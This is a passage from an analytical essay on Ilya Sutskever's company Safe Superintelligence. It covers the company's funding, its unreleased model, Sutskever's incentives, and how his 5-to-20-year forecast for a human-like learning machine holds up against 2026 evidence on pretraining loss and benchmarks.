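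The two companies did not disclose the size of the investment, but Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, put it at $5 billion, citing a person briefed on the deal. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) had reported an earlier Nvidia investment in April 2025. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, counts three rounds totaling about $8 billion: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and the $5 billion from Nvidia. Published totals vary. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for "more than $7 billion", and Globes also reports $7 billion. The $8 billion total fits best with Sutskever's own figure of $3 billion in November 2025, which equals the first two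 rounds combined.

With that much money, SSI can afford to wait longer. If it spent $1 billion a year, another made-up figure, $8 billion would last eight years. But ten times the computing power will presumably cost much more to run. In the July release, SSI still described itself as a straight-shot lab with one product, and neither Sutskever nor the company said when that product would be ready.

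### The model that did not appear

In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management invests in SSI, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that the company planned to release its first model that month. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the speculation that followed. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just gained access to a model that would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name it, but many people guessed it was SSI's because his firm is also an investor. Later that day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran passed on what he said was an unverified rumor that a lab outside the top few had made a breakthrough in continual learning (learning that continues after a system is in use).

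By the next day, Globes was citing unnamed experts who said the model might update its own connections as it read a document, whereas existing models keep new information only for the length of a conversation. It also reported that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. Sutskever said nothing, and SSI confirmed none of it. Baker, an investor, had made a specific claim, but Casado could have been talking about another company's model.

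August passed without a release. FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) reports that, as of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. There was still no sign of one in early December. FutureSearch gave SSI a 5 percent chance of showing anything before the end of the year. Its longer analysis gave a 42 percent chance that SSI will still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

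We can't learn much about timing from this silence. SSI said at the start that it would release nothing until it had a superintelligence, so outsiders would see the same thing whether the research was going well or badly. The silence does mean that the only support for the "worth scaling" claim comes from SSI and an investor that sells it chips.

### What he stands to gain

Sutskever has a financial interest in two of his claims. If people believe that superintelligence is near, SSI can raise money and hire more easily. If they believe that ideas matter more than computing power, a lab with about 50 employees looks like a serious rival to OpenAI.

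He also has a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at roughly $7 billion when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). His share of SSI is not public, but a quarter of the company would be worth $8 billion at the April 2025 valuation, so the two holdings could be about the same size.

The OpenAI stake doesn't weaken the first suspicion, because both companies become more valuable if investors think superintelligence is close. It does weaken the second, because when Sutskever told Patel that what other companies are doing will "go some distance and then peter out", he was criticizing the approach behind his own $7 billion stake. But a podcast remark probably has little effect on OpenAI's value, whereas SSI depends heavily on his reputation, so on balance he still gains from saying it.

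Sutskever's views on computing power have also tended to suit his position. In 2017, when he wanted Musk to pay for more processors, he argued that hardware limited what researchers could discover. In 2025, when SSI had less computing power than its rivals, he said that it had enough, and when Nvidia offered more, he said it was time to scale. Each change has an innocent explanation, since researchers had vastly more computing power in 2025 than in 2017, and an idea that passes small tests needs larger ones. But his opinion that ideas now matter most should carry less weight because he runs a small lab.

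He admitted to Patel, against his own interest, that timelines might be long, and he described SSI as "an attempt" to find out whether some promising ideas are correct. He also confirmed that he had turned down Meta's offer to buy SSI while it was raising money at the $32 billion valuation. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever took over his job. Someone who privately thought the ideas would fail would have had a strong reason to sell, so the refusal suggests that he believes in SSI's research, though he could believe in it and still expect it to take twenty years.

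## What does his forecast of 5 to 20 years claim, and how well has it held up?

Sutskever gave his most specific public forecast on 25 November 2025, in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel asked how long it would take to reach "this system you're describing, which can learn as well as a human" and which becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20." Patel checked that he meant years, and Sutskever said "Mhm."

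Counted from that day, the range runs from late 2030 to late 2045. Sutskever was speaking for himself. He didn't give a probability, name a most likely year or explain how he had arrived at the range. Its midpoint is 12.5 years, or spring 2038. But if he was thinking in multiples, as he was in 2023 when he said his error bars were "in log scale", the middle is 10 years, or late 2035, because 10 is twice 5 and half of 20.

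The question also covered two events, a machine coming to learn as well as a person and that machine becoming superhuman. The wording suggests the 5-to-20-year range applies to the first. Patel had described two ways the first could lead to the second. The learner might become good enough at AI research to improve itself, or thousands of copies might each learn a different job and then pool what they learned, which people can't do. Sutskever didn't choose between them. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible but said its speed was hard to know, because the world is big and different parts move at different speeds.

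### A learner instead of an expert

Sutskever thinks the term AGI has led people to aim at the wrong thing. By his account, it caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. Pre-training then seemed to deliver the opposite of narrow AI, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything. He told Patel that the ideas of AGI and pre-training "overshot the target", because a person isn't an AGI in this sense. People have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning instead.

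In 2023 he had told Patel that the average college undergraduate is an AGI. He now used the term instead for a machine that already knows how to do everything, and he wanted to build something else.

Sutskever wants to build a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows very little at first. Its makers would send it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn on the job by trial and error. Patel contrasted this with the AGI in OpenAI's charter, which can already do such jobs, and Sutskever agreed that he meant a mind that can learn to do them.

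So we can't read the forecast as a date for AGI in the charter's sense. A company might meet the charter's test by training a model separately for most of the jobs in the economy, without building the learner Sutskever describes. That learner would fail the test when it started work, because it would still have to learn the jobs. Sutskever also expected AI companies to earn "stupendous revenue" even if their current approach stalled.

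### Back to research

He divides the recent history of AI into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025. Researchers first tried one thing after another to see what worked, then had a recipe that companies loved because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model. Everyone did the same thing, until there were, in his words, "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". With text for pre-training running short, he thinks the field has returned to research, "just with big computers".

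Forecasters know roughly how much ten times the computing power will improve a model built with a known recipe, but they can't make a similar estimate for an idea nobody has had yet. This may be why Sutskever's range is so wide. By his dating, the previous age of research lasted eight years. Another of the same length would end in late 2033, well within his range. Sutskever didn't make this calculation, though, and one earlier period is weak evidence for how long the next will last.

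### The two students

The problem he most wants research to solve is generalization, or how well a system applies what it learned to situations it wasn't trained on. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His evidence was that they passed hard tests but had changed the economy much less than their scores would suggest. He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He suspected that companies were partly to blame, because the staff who invent practice tasks for reinforcement learning often take inspiration from the tests they want the next model to do well on.

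He illustrated the problem by comparing two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve coding puzzles against the clock. One practices for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel picked the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student, "but even more", because developers collect every programming problem there is and then generate extra ones.

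If the two students get the same score, an employer can't use it to tell them apart. But the second needed a hundredth of the practice, so they have much better sample efficiency. Sutskever's argument assumes that someone who learns from few examples will also cope better with unfamiliar work. That seems right for people, though he didn't say what causes it. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours, Sutskever replied that such students have "it", and that he had known one at university.

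The analogy leaves out that a trained model can be copied. A person who needs 10,000 hours of practice per occupation can master only a few, but a company can pay for the practice once and copy the result. A thousand occupations would take 10 million hours, and the company could spread that cost over millions of copies. It might automate much of the economy with models that, like the first student, need that much practice.

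Patel replied to this sort of argument the following month, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Labs were paying for practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI "is not imminent". People don't have to rehearse every program they might someday use. I think this reply works for jobs that depend on one employer's habits, customers and software, but less well for jobs that are much the same everywhere.

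### What the human advantage might be

Sutskever accepted that evolution may explain why people quickly learn tasks that rely on vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but has inherited excellent eyesight. But people also learn to program quickly and reliably, even though their distant ancestors never wrote software. He took this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period". The argument isn't conclusive, because programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning.

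Sutskever discussed one possible ingredient, the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going. In simple reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before a grader scores its answer, and it learns nothing until then. A value function can give feedback sooner, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suggested that emotions play a similar role in people. He recalled reading about a man who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but needed hours to choose his socks. But he also said that developers can do the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so he can't regard it as the whole answer.

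He wouldn't describe the rest. He told Patel that the human example pointed to "some machine learning principle" he had opinions about, but that circumstances made it hard to discuss. He also repeated his 2022 caution that human neurons may do more computing than people think.

Sutskever didn't connect either unknown with his range, but it's reasonable to infer they could widen it. If his principle is correct and works at scale, the learner could arrive near 2030. If it is wrong, someone has to find another, and nobody can say how long that will take. As for neurons, suppose human-like learning needs 1,000 times as much computing power as developers planned for. They would need five more years if their computing power grows fourfold each year, or ten if it only doubles. A wrong principle and a higher computing requirement together could push the date past 2045.

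### "Peter out"

Sutskever told Patel that current methods would "peter out", and immediately added that they would continue to improve without being "it". Within three days he posted a clarification on X, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress wouldn't stall, but "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) described the post as walking back his comments.

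In the post, Sutskever still says that current methods won't produce a human-like learner, which his forecast depends on. But he drops the claim that they will "peter out", which makes his position much harder to test. A stall in 2026 would have supported what he said in the interview. After the post, neither steady progress nor a record score is evidence against him, and he is wrong only if developers get a human-like learner by scaling what they already have.

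### Does he offer any evidence?

Critics complain that Sutskever forecasts a machine without giving any evidence that it is on the way, and they are right about the date. He gave no reason for a range of 5 to 20 years rather than 2 to 8 or 30 to 100, and he told Patel that these are systems "that we don't know how to build".

In the interview he made two points that bear on the complaint. He said first that people learn this way, which proves it can be done. Like his point in Toronto about the brain, this doesn't indicate when it will happen. He also said he couldn't discuss his method. SSI has an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, but a company with no good ideas could give the same reason, so the secrecy shouldn't make outsiders more confident. He could have given a probability, or named something he expected to see by 2028, without revealing his method.

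Sutskever gave good reasons to think that the models of 2025 learned poorly compared with people, so critics go too far if they mean that he has no evidence for anything. These are reasons to expect a wait, which gives the lower end of his range some support. The upper end has almost none, since it assumes that someone will find the missing principle within 20 years. He made a similar assumption in 2017, when he expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI within a few years of getting the hardware.

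### The evidence from 2026

Before late 2030, the forecast can be proved wrong only if the learner arrives early. The evidence so far concerns his reasons for the forecast.

One of those reasons was that the old recipe was giving diminishing returns. In November 2026, Pachocki, his successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI's intelligence comes mostly from training better predictors, and that other methods harness it. The figures cover 13 models, tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by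 about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability the models gave to the correct next word fragment had been rising by about 2 percent a year and then rose by about 17 percent a year.

Raschka (2026) concluded from the same data that *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. That is hard to reconcile with "peter out", though it fits the later post on X. But Sutskever spoke three months before the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. At OpenAI, at least, pre-training had been nearly flat for most of that time.

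The faster pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then caught up all at once in a model that also included two years of ordinary research. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), broader indices of capability didn't speed up along with the loss.

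A lower loss shows that a model predicts better, but it is little evidence of how efficiently the model learned. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient in computing power, while better methods made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Methods therefore improved efficiency by about 24 percent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain, the difference between Sutskever's two students, would take 21 years. The comparison is loose because the experiment measured computing power, while the students differ in hours of practice, and one good idea could beat the trend. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *The Case Against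 a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

The Remote Labor Index bears more directly on Sutskever's complaint that AI did better on tests than at useful work. Its score is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a month before the interview.

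If "peter out" meant that AI would stay bad at paid work, a high score would prove it wrong. But the index measures whether an agent can finish a project, not how much training that took or whether the agent would do better on its tenth project for the same client. Developers could reach a high score by giving the agent more practice of the 10,000-hour kind.

Several results from 2026 suggest that AI models still do better on tests than in real work. METR reported in its *Notes* in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for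 Google. Epoch AI, a research group, found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. On the fourth, models had five attempts to write working code for unusual problems, without outside tools. Epoch suggested that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. If so, the result is what we would expect from Sutskever's example of the first student.

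Measuring a model's consistency would test his claim about generalization more directly. Testers could ask a model the same easy questions repeatedly, with small changes each time, and count only the questions it always gets right.

A system that has really understood a question shouldn't fail when someone changes it slightly, so a sharp drop in the score would give Sutskever some support. But random slips could also produce a drop. A model that is right 97 percent of the time will get five independent tries in a row right about 86 percent of the time, even if the changes don't confuse it. The questions would also have to come from newer skills such as math and programming, because Sutskever thought evolution might explain the human advantage in vision. Like the loss and the Remote Labor Index, the test would measure what a finished model can do, not whether it can learn a new job as quickly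 as a person.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Sutskever's range begins at about that time. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Even the later of those dates is about a year before Sutskever's earliest.
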